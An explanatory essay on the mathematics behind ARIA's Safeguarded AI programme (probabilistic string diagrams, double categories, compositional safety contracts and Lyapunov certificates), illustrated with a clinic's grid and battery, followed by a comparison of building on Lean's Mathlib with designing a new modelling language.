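An inverter turns direct current from a battery into alternating current, so it can power devices that run on alternating current. A *category* describes this kind of arrangement in general. It has *objects*, which here are the kinds of input and output, and *arrows*, the systems that turn one kind into another. Whenever the output of one arrow matches the input of the next, the two combine into a single arrow. In a chain of three arrows, joining the first two or the last two first gives the same result. Every object also has an arrow that changes nothing, like an ideal cable.

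Systems can also run side by side. Mathematicians call a category *monoidal* if it has a suitable rule for combining systems this way, and they write its arrows as *string diagrams*, in which boxes stand for systems and wires for their inputs and outputs. Engineers have long drawn similar pictures, but a string diagram is also a formula. Moving the boxes without changing the connections does not change its meaning, so two people who lay out the same system differently have written the same model.

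*Completeness for Probabilistic Boolean Tapes* (Bonchi and Cioffo, 2026), which ARIA helped to fund, describes a small language of this kind. Each wire carries a 0 or a 1. The boxes include "and" and "not" gates, a box that copies its input and a box that throws its input away. Another box compares two inputs and passes on their common value, or gives no result if they differ. There is also a biased coin, which produces 1 with a chosen probability.

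Each box in these diagrams gets its meaning from a table that lists the probability of every output for every input. Two rules combine these tables into one for the whole diagram. The first multiplies the probabilities of boxes that are side by side. The second, for boxes in a row, multiplies the probabilities along each route and adds up the results over all the values that the wire between them can carry. A translation that respects joining in this way is called a *functor*, hence the name "functorial semantics". An engineer can therefore replace a box with any other that has the same table without changing the meaning of the larger diagram.

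Copying a random result is different from generating two results independently. An "and" gate outputs 1 with probability 1/2 if a copy box sends it two copies of one fair coin flip, but with probability 1/4 if its inputs come from two separate coins. Someone who writes $x$ for "a fair coin" would write "$x$ and $x$" in both cases, but the diagrams are different.

Bonchi and Cioffo's main result is a *complete* set of rules for such circuits, meaning that the rules can prove any two circuits equal if they have the same table. An earlier system, in *A Complete Axiomatisation of Equivalence for Discrete Probabilistic Programming* (2024), treats two circuits as equal even if all their probabilities differ by the same factor. This makes sense for programs that condition on evidence, because they rescale their probabilities at the end, but it would be dangerous when checking a safety limit. A circuit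 that gives "blackout" with probability 0.0015, "lights on" with 0.4985, and otherwise no result would count as equal to one that gives 0.003 and 0.997, even though only the first meets a blackout limit of 0.002.

The proof uses *tapes*, a richer kind of diagram that can also show alternative systems, only one of which runs. *Convex Biproducts, Stochastic Matrices and Tape Diagrams* (2026) shows that each tape amounts to a table whose entries are string diagrams with probabilities attached. The clinic's row for "mains on" might give weight 0.98 to the diagram for charging the battery and 0.02 to the diagram for switching over. Tapes are a natural way to write a system with modes, but the wires in Bonchi and Cioffo's language carry only zeros and ones, so a battery's charge would still need rounding.

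### Joining the clinic's grid and battery

The clinic has a blackout if the grid fails and the battery doesn't start. In a diagram, the grid box outputs 1 if the grid fails in a given hour, the battery box outputs 1 if the battery would not start in that hour, and an "and" gate combines them. The probability ranges are still [0.01, 0.03] for the grid and [0.02, 0.05] for the battery. Suppose the probability of a blackout in any hour must be at most 0.002.

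If the two boxes stand side by side and share no wire, the failures are independent, so the failure probabilities multiply. The blackout probability then lies between 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 and 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, so the clinic meets the limit.

Now suppose the measurements are the same but nobody knows how the failures are related. Let $t$ be the probability that both components fail, causing a blackout. At the worst values, 0.03 for the grid and 0.05 for the battery, the grid alone fails with probability 0.03 − $t$, the battery alone fails with probability 0.05 − $t$, and neither fails with probability 0.92 + $t$. None of these can be negative, so the blackout probability can be anything from 0 to 0.03. The upper end is 15 times the limit, reached when the battery fails in every hour in which the grid fails.

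A shared cause can push the blackout probability above the limit. Suppose a storm has probability 0.2. The grid fails with probability 0.07 in a storm and 0.02 otherwise, which averages 0.03. The battery is in a basement that floods, so it fails with probability 0.17 in a storm and 0.02 otherwise, which averages 0.05. If the failures are independent given the weather, the blackout probability is 0.2 × 0.07 × 0.17 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0027. This is above the limit, although neither component's overall failure probability has risen.

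Each of these situations has its own diagram:

| Diagram | Assumption | Blackout probability |
|---|---|---|
| Separate boxes for grid and battery | The failures are independent | 0.0002 to 0.0015 |
| A weather box whose output goes through a copy box to both | The weather is the only link | 0.0027 with the figures above |
| One box with two outputs | None about dependence | 0 to 0.03 |

The relevant battery failure rate is the rate during grid failures. If the grid fails with probability 0.03, the clinic meets the limit as long as the battery then fails at most one time in 15. Engineers can multiply the grid and battery probabilities without assuming independence if they measured the battery's range of [0.02, 0.05] during real outages, but not if they measured it in monthly tests on calm days.

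ARIA also funds work on diagrams that include unknowns with no assigned probabilities. In *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) draw the named unknowns of Liell-Cock and Staton as extra wires, separate from a box's inputs and outputs. If the grid and the battery each have one such unknown, the joined model has four probability tables, one for each combination of the unknowns' values, with blackout probabilities of 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.0006 and 0.0015. If a single wire branches to two boxes, both depend on the same unknown.

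The assumption of independence remains even with these extra wires, because the failures are still independent within each of the four settings. A modeller who knows nothing about the dependence between the failures has to draw one box with two outputs and use the unknown to select between joint tables, such as those with $t=0$ and $t=0.03$.

Sarkis and Zanasi use the same device for *interventions*, in which someone forces a variable to take a particular value and the model predicts what follows. The clinic could use interventions to compare its AI controller with one that does nothing. Interventions are not enough for ARIA's sample specification, which compares individual histories.

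According to ARIA's project list, Paweł Sobociński's group in Tallinn is combining probabilistic string diagrams with diagrams for logic, so that people can draw specifications as well as models. *Partial Markov Categories* (2025) presents a related theory of random processes that may give no result. Its notation requires modellers to state their assumptions about chance and partiality, which is valuable, but those assumptions can still be false. The diagram with separate boxes is the easiest to draw and the most optimistic of the three in the table. Modelling software should probably prompt modellers for a reason whenever two random boxes have no common source.

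### Why one framework might hold every kind of model

Ammann justifies ARIA's bet on category theory by arguing that a single framework could hold Petri nets, hybrid automata, electronic circuits and string diagrams. All of these are diagrams in the categorical sense, meaning collections of objects related by specific rules. This argument is weak as it stands, because diagrams can be combined only if their rules for joining match. A train map and a family tree are also collections of related objects, but they can't be combined.

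The rules for joining models depend on the kind of model. Two Petri nets are glued together at a part they share. For example, a net for repairs and a net for deliveries may share the place that holds spare parts. Circuits are joined by sharing variables, such as the voltage at a common terminal. A controller is joined to a battery by feeding a signal from an output to an input. In its 2024 call, ARIA suggests tools including *limits*, which collect the combinations of behaviour that agree where systems meet, and *colimits*, which glue pieces together. ARIA also proposes "lax" versions of both, which replace some of the required equations with one-way relations.

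*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) gives a better argument for the bet. People who work on different problems need different definitions of "system", so Libkind and Myers don't look for a single one. They ask only for answers to the same questions in each case: what a system is, what its *interface* is (the part through which it interacts with its surroundings), how interfaces can connect and what system results, and when one system simplifies or simulates another. They call a full set of answers a *systems theory*, and they give general recipes that produce such theories for gluing, for sharing variables and for feeding outputs to inputs.

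The common framework is like a standard form for describing modelling languages, so software could handle joining once for all of them. Models in different languages still can't be joined directly. To join a Petri net of the clinic's spare parts supply to a differential equation for its battery, someone has to translate both into one theory and prove that the translation respects joining. Libkind and Myers's recipes produce some of these translations automatically. Amar Hadzihasanovic, also in Tallinn, is working for ARIA on a harder case, Petri nets whose places and events change when the system switches mode.

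### Double categories: joining and comparing

Engineers compare models as well as join them, for example when they replace a detailed battery model with a simpler one. Libkind and Myers point out that the two standard categorical treatments of systems describe joining well but leave out the maps between systems. A *double category* includes both joining and maps. Its objects are interfaces, and it has two kinds of arrow. Libkind and Myers draw one kind across the page to join systems through their interfaces, and the other down the page to compare them.

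Suppose a detailed model of the battery tracks its charge and age, and the charge falls by 10 percentage points in every hour on battery power. A simpler model tracks only the charge. Dropping the age is a proper map from the detailed model to the simpler one if running the detailed model for an hour and then dropping the age gives the same result as dropping the age first and then running the simpler model for an hour. The results match here because the loss is always 10 points. But if older batteries lost charge faster, two batteries with the same charge but different ages would soon have different charges, and the map would no longer be proper. The engineer would then have to keep the age or use a simpler model that allows a range of losses.

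A history of a system is also a map, from a clock to the system. The clock's states are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it moves on by one at each tick. A map from the clock to the battery assigns a battery state to each tick, and each state must follow from the one before, so the map is one possible history of the battery. Applying the simplifying map to each state in that history gives a history of the simple battery. Every history of the detailed model therefore has a counterpart in the simple one, which makes the simple battery a sound abstraction in ARIA's sense.

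*Squares* connect the two directions. Suppose an engineer has shown that the simple battery model is a proper simplification of the detailed one, and joins each to the same grid to make two models of the clinic. If the comparison also fits the connection between battery and grid, it follows from the definitions of a double category that the simple clinic model is a simplification of the detailed one, so the engineer doesn't have to justify the simplification again for the whole clinic.

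The connection matters because simplifying a model often changes its interface. A detailed battery model may output a voltage, while a simpler one outputs only "on" or "off". Earlier categorical work by John Baez and colleagues included maps only between systems with identical interfaces. Libkind and Myers allow the interfaces to differ.

The word "operadic" refers to *operads*, which describe ways to combine several things into one. For example, a wiring diagram with three empty slots turns any three systems that fit the slots into one larger system. In Libkind and Myers's formal definition, the interfaces and the ways to connect them form a double category, which acts on a collection of systems and their maps. They state the exact relation between this structure and "double operads" only as a conjecture.

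The two notations don't yet fit together well. A string diagram uses the width of the page to show systems joined in sequence and the height to show systems running side by side. A double category already needs both dimensions for its two kinds of arrow, so showing systems side by side would need a third. Sarkis and Zanasi write that they know of no general notation for this case, although some work exists. This matters for ARIA because it wants models that experts can read as drawings, and its researchers favour double categories in which systems can run side by side.

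### The consensus of March 2024

ARIA's researchers moved towards double categories early. In the summary of their March 2024 meeting in Birmingham, Dalrymple reports an "emerging consensus" that systems and specifications should form two separate double categories. Both would get their meaning from *spans*, or something similar, and proof certificates would get theirs from maps between spans.

A span is a set with two functions out of it. For the battery, the set contains all its possible histories. One function maps each history to what happens at the terminals on the grid's side, and the other to what happens on the clinic's side. Joining the battery to the grid means keeping only the pairs of battery and grid histories that agree at the terminals they share.

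A specification can take the same form, with the acceptable histories as its set. The battery meets its specification if a map sends each of its histories to an acceptable one that looks the same at the terminals. If acceptability depends only on what is visible at the terminals, there is at most one such map, and only its existence matters. A richer specification can also record *why* a history is acceptable. The map must then assign a reason to every history, which is close to what people expect of a certificate.

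How to represent chance remained unsolved. Ordinary relations record only whether one state can lead to another, so the participants asked whether other values could replace "yes" and "no" to record imprecise probabilities. These values would have to form a *quantale*, meaning that they have an order and a compatible multiplication. The numbers from 0 to 1 do not work because a quantale combines several routes to the same outcome by taking the largest value, whereas their probabilities should be added. If a blackout can happen in two separate ways, each with probability 0.0015, the calculation would give 0.0015 instead of 0.003, and the clinic would appear to meet its limit.

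The consensus is also weaker evidence for category theory than it may seem, because ARIA had chosen the participants as a group "centred in applied category theory", with links to formal verification, AI safety and machine learning. A group of control engineers might have preferred a different approach.

### Proofs that survive joining

The most concrete result for safety proofs is in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* by Capucci and Myers (2026), both of whom ARIA funds. A component is rarely safe in every environment, so a proof that it is safe has to assume something about its surroundings. *Assume-guarantee reasoning*, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in the 1980s, gives every component an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs.

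Their basic example is a *Moore machine*, a system with a state $s$, an output $v(s)$ that depends only on the state, and a rule $u(s,i)$ that gives the next state for an input $i$. Write $\varphi$ for "the state is safe", $\alpha$ for the assumption and $\gamma$ for the guarantee. The machine meets its contract if

$$\varphi(s)\wedge\alpha(i)\Rightarrow\varphi(u(s,i)),\qquad \varphi(s)\Rightarrow\gamma(v(s)).$$

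In words, a safe state with an acceptable input leads to another safe state, and every safe state produces an output that satisfies the guarantee.

Suppose the clinic's battery stays below 40 degrees and gives off at most 500 watts of heat as long as the room is below 30 degrees. An air conditioner keeps the room below 30 degrees as long as the battery gives off at most 500 watts and the outdoor temperature is below 35 degrees. Capucci and Myers prove that the joined system is safe if the wiring meets two conditions: the parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outdoors, must imply every part's assumption, and the parts' guarantees must imply the guarantee for the whole. Both conditions hold here, so the battery stays below 40 degrees and the room below 30 whenever the outdoor temperature is below 35.

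This argument is sound even though each device relies on the other, because the outputs depend only on the current state. If both devices start in a safe state, both guarantees hold, so each device receives an acceptable input and is safe at the next step. The same reasoning applies to every later step. If the clinic installs a second battery, the heat may reach 1,000 watts. The wiring check then fails immediately, although the proof for each battery is still valid.

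A second rule is for comparing systems. If there is a proper map from a detailed system to a simplified one, and the simplified system meets a contract, then the detailed system meets the corresponding contract. The two rules correspond to the two directions of the double category. Capucci and Myers obtain both from one construction that includes contracts alongside the systems and the wiring.

A *Lyapunov function* is used to study stability. It gives a number for how far a system is from where it should be, much as a marble's height in a bowl measures its distance from the bottom. *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) describes it as an energy-like quantity. If it never increases, the system never moves to a higher level than it started from, and this can be known without solving the equations of motion. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (2025)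 treats a Lyapunov function as a map from the system to the "simplest" stable system, which makes it another arrow in the comparing direction.

A component with an input can't promise that the error will shrink, because the input may keep disturbing it. It can promise that small disturbances cause only small errors. To prove this near the desired state, it is enough to find a suitable function $\varphi$ of the state $x$ with

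$$\frac{d}{dt}\varphi(x)\le\alpha(a)-\kappa(\varphi(x)),$$

where $a$ is the disturbance. The term $\alpha(a)$ limits how fast the disturbance can raise $\varphi$, and $\kappa(\varphi(x))$ is how fast the system brings it down by itself.

For example, let $x$ be the voltage error of the clinic's inverter, with $dx/dt=-x+a$. For $\varphi=x^2$, the rate of change is $-2x^2+2xa$, which is at most $a^2-x^2$. Now let the inverter feed a ventilator whose motor has an error $y$, with $dy/dt=-y+\tfrac12x$. The same calculation shows that $y^2$ changes at a rate of at most $\tfrac14x^2-y^2$. Adding the two gives

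$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)\le a^2-\tfrac34x^2-y^2\le a^2-\tfrac34(x^2+y^2),$$

so the sum is a Lyapunov function for the pair. A quarter of the inverter's own decay goes to offset the disturbance that it passes on. Capucci and Myers call this quantity the *slack*, and their condition is that enough decay must remain after subtracting it.

Whether the condition holds depends on the functions the two teams chose. If the ventilator is four times as sensitive, with $dy/dt=-y+2x$, the disturbance term becomes $4x^2$. This exceeds the inverter's decay of $x^2$, so the simple sum fails. The pair is still stable, and $8x^2+y^2$ proves it, because its rate of change is at most $8a^2-4x^2-y^2$. So two correct certificates may not combine until someone rescales one of them. An AI system could search for the right scale.

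Some limits of this work matter for the clinic. The contracts cover properties of the form "the state stays safe", and Capucci and Myers leave more general claims about behaviour over time, along with any practical software, to future work. Their Lyapunov result requires smooth equations, so it does not cover the jump from mains to battery, and it does not cover probabilities either. Their framework does include some random systems, but placing two side by side multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. The general construction for yes-or-no contracts doesn't extend to Lyapunov functions, so they had to build a separate one with the same pattern of joining.

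### What appears only in the whole

The usual argument for composition is that it reduces the number of states to check. Ten components with 100 states each have 1,000 states in total if engineers check them separately, but the joined system can have $100^{10}$, or a hundred billion billion. Contracts avoid this growth only if someone finds assumptions weak enough for the other parts to satisfy and strong enough to prove something, and finding them can be as hard as the original problem.

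Some dangers also can't be found by examining the parts separately. Suppose the clinic has two inverters, and each adjusts its voltage in response to the other's error, so that the errors $x$ and $y$ follow $dx/dt=-x+2y$ and $dy/dt=-y+2x$. Each inverter alone is stable, as the ventilator was. But if both errors start at 1 volt, both grow as $e^t$ and pass 100 volts within five units of time. Rescaling, which fixed the proof for the chain, can't help with this loop because the system really is unstable.

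Connections can have the same effect. One wiring map may show that a lightning surge can travel from the power line to the substation, and another that it can travel from there to the ventilators. Neither map contains a path from the line to the ventilators, but the joined map does. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), a textbook on Ammann's reading list, introduces its subject with effects of this kind. Petri nets behave similarly. A repair crew with one spare part in store can make only one repair, but attaching a net for deliveries removes that limit.

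| Property | When it carries over from the parts to the whole |
|---|---|
| The state stays safe | If the parts' guarantees imply each other's assumptions |
| Small disturbances cause small errors | In a chain, if the certificates fit together; in a loop, only if the feedback is weak enough |
| A bound on the chance that several parts fail | If the model states how the failures depend on each other |
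| A surge cannot reach the ventilators | Only after a check of the paths through shared connections |
| The system never gets stuck | Not from the parts alone, since two devices may each wait for the other to start |

Libkind and Myers concede that the behaviour of a whole cannot always be described through its parts, but write that one can often derive some of it and then study the difference. It seems right to expect the same of ARIA's language. Composition will let engineers reuse many proofs, but they will still need new proofs for the connections.

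### Is category theory worth the trouble?

A control engineer could fairly object that much of this is old. Pnueli's method is about 40 years old and is now a standard tool. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag had already shown that if each component in a chain responds mildly to disturbances, so does the whole chain, and Capucci and Myers take their example from his account. The engineer could add that Capucci and Myers had to define a "symmetric monoidal loose right module" to reach their result. ARIA itself described some of the concepts as "arcane" in its 2024 call and offered to pay for videos and tutorials that explain them.

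The strongest argument for using category theory is that the existing results are scattered across separate fields. Software verification has rules for contracts and control theory has rules for stability, but people in one field often don't know the other's. In its call, ARIA describes this fragmentation as part of the problem. Ten kinds of model make 45 pairs, and without a common form each pair may need its own joining rules. Capucci and Myers show that contracts for software-like machines and stability proofs for differential equations follow the same pattern, which could let one program manage both. This would matter most for AI agents, which can apply a general rule thousands of times.

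Bonchi and Cioffo know of no earlier complete set of rules for Boolean circuits that may give no result. Complete rules help software decide whether two versions of a model mean the same thing.

On present evidence, there is a good case for using category theory to organise models and keep track of their assumptions, but it is much less clear that it makes proofs easier to find. A direct trial would help. Two teams could model the same clinic, one using contracts in an established verification tool and the other using the categorical rules, and then replace the battery. The trial would compare how many proofs each team has to redo and whether either tool accepts the assumption of independence without flagging it.

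## Extending Mathlib or designing a new language

Credal sets, double categories and safety contracts are all mathematics, so a library on top of Mathlib could define them. Whether ARIA was right to aim for a new language depends on whether models need a form that a library of theorems can't provide, since any missing theorems could be added to Mathlib.

### What ARIA has said about Lean

ARIA's calls and programme theses contain no argument against Mathlib by name, so any account of its reasons is partly a reconstruction. ARIA's comments on Lean itself are favourable. The 2024 theory call mentions "formal criteria" alongside Lean 4, and one applicant asked what the phrase meant. *Safeguarded AI Clarification questions* answers that it meant the theorems applicants hoped to prove, such as the main result of a future paper. Applicants did not have to write them in Lean. ARIA was not yet paying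 for software, but it made an exception for researchers who wanted to develop their theory in a proof assistant.

Lean has remained part of the programme since then. ARIA's backend call includes a connection to a Lean 4 language server, a program that checks Lean code for an editor or other software. In its May 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA gave a formally verified proof kernel as an example of a project it might fund, and said that building a fast one for a logic as rich as Lean 4's was an open problem. The programme is also producing Kolm, an early-stage proof database meant to work with Lean, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, which covers an interview with Dalrymple.

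Some of ARIA's stated reasons bear on this choice, though they don't mention Mathlib. ARIA told applicants that automation should come mainly from AI tools, rather than from people constructing proofs or from fixed decision procedures. It thinks this changes which kinds of proof are convenient. For example, people would find it impractical to work with a neural barrier certificate, which is a trained network that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones, but an AI system might not.

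Ammann argues that today's proof infrastructure was built for humans. The thesis calls for storing models and proofs as structured objects instead of source files, and for checking that doesn't have to pass through one kernel in sequence. It also lists small trusted kernels and dependent type theory, the kind of logic Lean uses, among the achievements to build on, so Ammann's criticism is of the tools around the logic.

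Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs, of the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), planned a new type theory because, according to ARIA's description of the project, existing languages do not support certain categorical structures. Theirs is the only funded project whose stated reason concerns the logic itself. ARIA now lists the project as closed, which may mean only that its funding period ended.

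### Four ways to build the language

The simplest option is a library on top of Mathlib. The model of the clinic would be an ordinary Lean definition, and its certificate would be a Lean theorem stating that the probability of a blackout in any hour is at most 0.002.

The next option is a modelling language embedded in Lean. The model of the clinic would then be a piece of data, such as a tree with nodes for the grid, the battery and the "and" gate that joins them. A Lean definition would map every such tree to its meaning, in this case a table of probabilities.

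Radix, a small programming language embedded in Lean, gives an idea of the work involved. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how ten AI agents built it in one weekend, without de Moura writing any of the code. Radix has about 7,400 lines of code, including sixteen rules that define what its programs do and 52 theorems, some of which prove that five optimisations never change a program's result. It works with whole numbers and arrays, so the agents did not have to deal with probabilities or continuous time. Even so, the routine parts of an embedded language now seem to take little work to build.

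ARIA could also design a separate language and translate its models into Lean for the proofs. Microsoft does something similar with SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library. Programmers write in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates their code into Lean, where other engineers prove it correct. According to Lean's developers, the team verifies the code as the programmers wrote it and adapts the proofs when the code changes. This approach could let domain experts keep their own notation. But a translation error could make a proof apply to the wrong model. If the translator treated the battery's failure range of 0.02 to 0.05 as percentages, Lean would accept a valid proof about a battery 100 times less likely to fail than the real one.

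The last option is a separate language with its own checker. This can be attractive for a narrow kind of certificate. For example, a checker for a branch-and-bound tree can be short and fast, because it only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic in each case is right. But someone still has to prove that passing these checks implies the bound on harm, and that proof may need a lot of mathematics.

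| Option | What the team can reuse | What it must build | What users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library on top of Mathlib | Mathlib, and Lean's automation, editor and kernel | Definitions of models, specifications and contracts, with their basic theorems | The kernel and the definitions |
| A language embedded in Lean | The same | A syntax and semantics as well, and tools for editing models | The kernel and the semantics |
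| A separate language that exports to Lean | Mathlib and the kernel | The whole language and a translator | The kernel, the semantics and the translator |
| A separate language with its own checker | Published theory and existing certificate formats | Everything, including the mathematics behind the proofs | The new checker and the semantics |

ARIA's backend call is closest to the last row, but adds a link to Lean. In the call, ARIA asks for type-checking of models and proof-checking in several formats.

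Lean does better in the last column for general proofs. Its kernel has independent counterparts written in Rust and in Lean itself, and Lean's developers run a public site where anyone can submit another. If two kernels give different results for a proof, at least one of them has a bug. A new checker would start with few reviewers and no independent implementations to compare it with. ARIA warns that AI systems searching for proofs will find any flaw in a checker that lets a false proof through. A narrow checker for one kind of certificate is less worrying because it may be small enough for someone to verify in full.

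### What Mathlib contains

By June 2026, Mathlib had more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors. De Moura estimated in March that it needed fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research mathematics. That estimate isn't quite the measure ARIA needs, because defining a solution to a stochastic differential equation is much less work than proving that solutions exist. Engineering also depends on a good deal of mathematics that researchers no longer find interesting.

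The clinic is a better test. An hour-by-hour model of it needs a *Markov kernel*, a rule that gives, for each present state, a probability distribution over the next one. A claim such as "the mains eventually comes back" has no time limit, so it also needs a distribution over infinite histories. The *Ionescu-Tulcea theorem* shows that a starting distribution and a kernel for each step determine exactly one such distribution, even if the kernels depend on the whole past. Mathlib has had Markov kernels for several years, and contributors added the theorem in 2025.

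Mathlib also has a theory of *martingales*, random quantities whose expected next value always equals their present value. The most useful variant for safety proofs is the *supermartingale*, whose expected next value is never higher than its present one. Suppose that the probability of a blackout in any hour is at most 0.0015, whatever happened earlier. Define a quantity that equals 1 once a blackout has happened and, before that, 0.0015 times the number of hours left in the day. In each hour before a blackout, the risk of jumping to 1 raises the expected value by at most 0.0015, and the passing of the hour lowers it by 0.0015, so the quantity is a supermartingale. It starts at 24 × 0.0015 = 0.036. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 0.036 reaches 1 with probability at most 0.036, so the probability of a blackout that day is at most 0.036.

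The general fact in the last step needs only one proof, which belongs in a library. For a new model, a checker then only has to confirm the inequality for each hour.

Some items on ARIA's list, such as partial differential equations with random terms, require far more mathematics than this. But gaps in Mathlib are a poor argument for a new language, because a new language starts with no theorems. Its designers would have to prove the missing results as well as the thousands of supporting results that Mathlib already has.

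The argument is less clear-cut when a project needs a different foundation for probability. Ohad Kammar's team in Edinburgh, whose project ARIA also lists as closed, set out to build a language on *quasi-Borel spaces*. Standard probability theory, which Mathlib follows, begins by choosing the sets of outcomes that will have probabilities. This works badly for random functions. A modeller might want to draw a random curve of the clinic's demand over the day and pass it to another part of the model, but no choice of sets on the space of all such curves makes reading off the demand at a given time a well-behaved operation. Quasi-Borel spaces avoid the problem by starting from the allowed ways of generating random values.

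Kammar's team planned to embed other researchers' formalisms in this setting, or this setting in theirs. Lean's logic is general enough for a library to define quasi-Borel spaces, so the gap is still in library content. However, the new definitions would not be useful until someone connected them to Mathlib's existing theorems.

People who need material outside pure mathematics have tended to start their own libraries. CSLib aims to be a Mathlib for computer science, with people from Stanford, Amazon and Google DeepMind on its steering committee, and PhysLean covers physics. Mathlib's maintainers would have little reason to accept a model of a clinic's battery, so the realistic alternative to ARIA's language was probably a similar separate library for engineered systems.

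### SampCert, software that depends on Mathlib

The strongest case for reuse is SampCert, a Lean library of verified privacy software from Amazon Web Services. Organisations that publish statistics about people can add random noise to hide whether any one person is in the data. *Differential privacy* makes this exact. A method $M$ satisfies it, with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, if for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person, and any set $S$ of results,

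$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S).$$

For example, the clinic might publish its number of ventilator patients after adding a whole number $k$, chosen with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|k|}$. It publishes "10" with probability proportional to $e^{-3\varepsilon}$ if the true number is 7, and $e^{-2\varepsilon}$ if it is 8. The second probability is $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the first, or about 1.105 times when $\varepsilon=0.1$, so a reader learns little about the eighth patient from the published number. The definition of differential privacy is a linear inequality between two probabilities. ARIA wants its certificates to support claims of the same form, but its probabilities concern different times rather than different datasets.

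SampCert also produces noise that follows a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. Proofs about this distribution have to compare infinite sums. The Poisson summation formula, a result from Fourier analysis, turns each sum into another that is easier to bound, and the SampCert team could take the formula from Mathlib. De Moura (2025) says in *Verified Collaboration* that SampCert "would not exist without Mathlib". He created Lean and works for Amazon, so he is not neutral, but anyone can confirm in the code that SampCert depends on Mathlib for this formula. In a new language, the team would have had to build up Fourier analysis before proving that the bell-curve noise protects privacy.

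The library has more than 12,000 lines of proof, and Amazon uses it in a commercial product. Lean's developers report that the library's bell-curve sampler is more than twice as fast as the one in diffprivlib, another privacy library. Jean-Baptiste Tristan, who led the project, could optimise the code aggressively because Lean would reject any change that introduced an error.

SampCert is an easier case than ARIA's in some respects. Its random values are whole numbers, it includes no physical system, and researchers had settled the definition of privacy years earlier. The clinic's model, by contrast, would change whenever someone bought a battery. Staying in Lean also does not remove the need to trust other programs. A custom tool extracts SampCert's deployed code from the Lean source, bypassing Lean's own compiler, so users have to trust that tool as well as the kernel.

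### Models that engineers can edit and run

Mathlib's contributors build it around theorems, which others rely on once someone has proved them. Engineers, by contrast, edit a world model, run it, compare versions and replace its parts.

In a plain library, the clinic might be a function that takes the present state and returns a distribution over the next one. Lean can prove theorems about this function, but another function can't look inside it to count the batteries or swap one for a cheaper one. Lean's tools can inspect the function's source code, but a theorem about all possible clinics can't refer to that code. In an embedded language, the clinic is a tree and the battery is one of its branches, so a program can easily count the batteries or replace one, and a theorem can state how the replacement affects the blackout probability.

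Lean generally can't execute a definition that uses Mathlib's real numbers, because they are ideal objects with infinitely many digits. But engineers need to run their models, and ARIA wants tools that show users sample histories and compare live measurements with the model's predictions. The usual solution is to write a second version that a computer can run and prove that it agrees with the first. The Radix agents did this by writing an interpreter and proving that it gives a result exactly when the 16 rules do. For a battery's charge, the two versions would agree only approximately, so the proof would also have to bound the rounding errors.

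ARIA wants certificates to survive edits, and proofs in Lean already survive some. De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on a project whose main theorem contained the constant 12. When a new paper improved the constant to 11, the team changed the number in the theorem, and about 90 per cent of the thousands of lines of proof still worked.

The newsletter *July October 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* reports that people around ARIA's programme treat specifications and world models as structured data, and want version control that doesn't flatten them into plain text. Mathlib's contributors work with text files, but a new logic wouldn't provide structured storage either. That would come from a database, which could equally hold models written in a language embedded in Lean.

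Special rules for models don't require a new logic either. Liell-Cock and Staton's Haskell library, for example, enforces the rules for named unknowns inside a general-purpose language. Lean's type system is at least as expressive as ordinary Haskell's, so a similar embedding in Lean should be possible.

GLAIVE's reason for a new type theory is harder to answer. Its list of unsupported structures includes functors and Kan extensions, both of which Mathlib defines, so the complaint must be that these structures are awkward to use in existing languages. For example, if an engineer joins the grid to the battery and then adds the switch, the histories of the whole system might have the form ((grid, battery), switch). If the engineer joins the battery and switch first, the form is (grid, (battery, switch)). An engineer would call these the same system, but Lean treats them as different types,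 so users have to insert a conversion wherever the two meet. In a model with hundreds of parts, these conversions could take up more of a proof than the safety argument.

A type theory that handled these conversions automatically would offer a real advantage that additions to Mathlib could not. An easier remedy is an embedded language that stores a model as a list of boxes and a list of connections, with no brackets. Engineers could then join parts in any order and get the same data, apart from the order of the lists. The conversions would remain in the theorems about what such diagrams mean, but experts would have to prove those theorems only once.

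### Speed and changing versions

Ammann's worry about a serial kernel applies mainly to very large proofs. Different processors can check different theorems, because each proof relies only on the statements of earlier theorems, not their proofs. A single proof with millions of steps is harder to divide among processors.

Lean's developers acknowledge a related problem in software verification. To prove a program correct, a tool first breaks the claim into many small obligations, and this step has scaled badly in proof assistants. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced the problem to a toy program that copies an input $b$ into $a$, then repeatedly doubles $a$ and subtracts $b$. Since $2b-b=b$, each round leaves $a$ unchanged. The task is to prove this for a program with $n$ rounds written out one after another. With Lean's standard automation framework, the proof time grew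 faster than the length of the program.

Lean's developers responded with a new framework, SymM, in which the time grows linearly with the length up to at least 1,000 rounds. They also moved Velvet to SymM. Velvet is a tool built in Lean that works like Dafny, a language with automatic verification. It had been about three times slower than Dafny, but in preliminary results after the move it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. This supports Ammann's view that proof assistants need redesigning for larger tasks, and it also shows that such a redesign can be done within Lean.

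De Moura expects AI to be Lean's main user and has announced changes to suit it, including support for 100 times more formalised mathematics and more than 100 times faster interaction between AI systems and Lean. These were plans in March 2026, so they aren't yet evidence that Lean will meet ARIA's needs. But they weaken the argument that Lean is for humans and ARIA's language is for machines.

Large neural networks are a better reason to build separate software. A network with $10^8$ parameters takes up 400 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Lean could represent every parameter as a logical expression, but each would take up much more space, and a proof that justified every multiplication separately would be enormous. It makes more sense to keep the parameters in an ordinary numerical file and use a specialised checker, which someone could prove correct in Lean.

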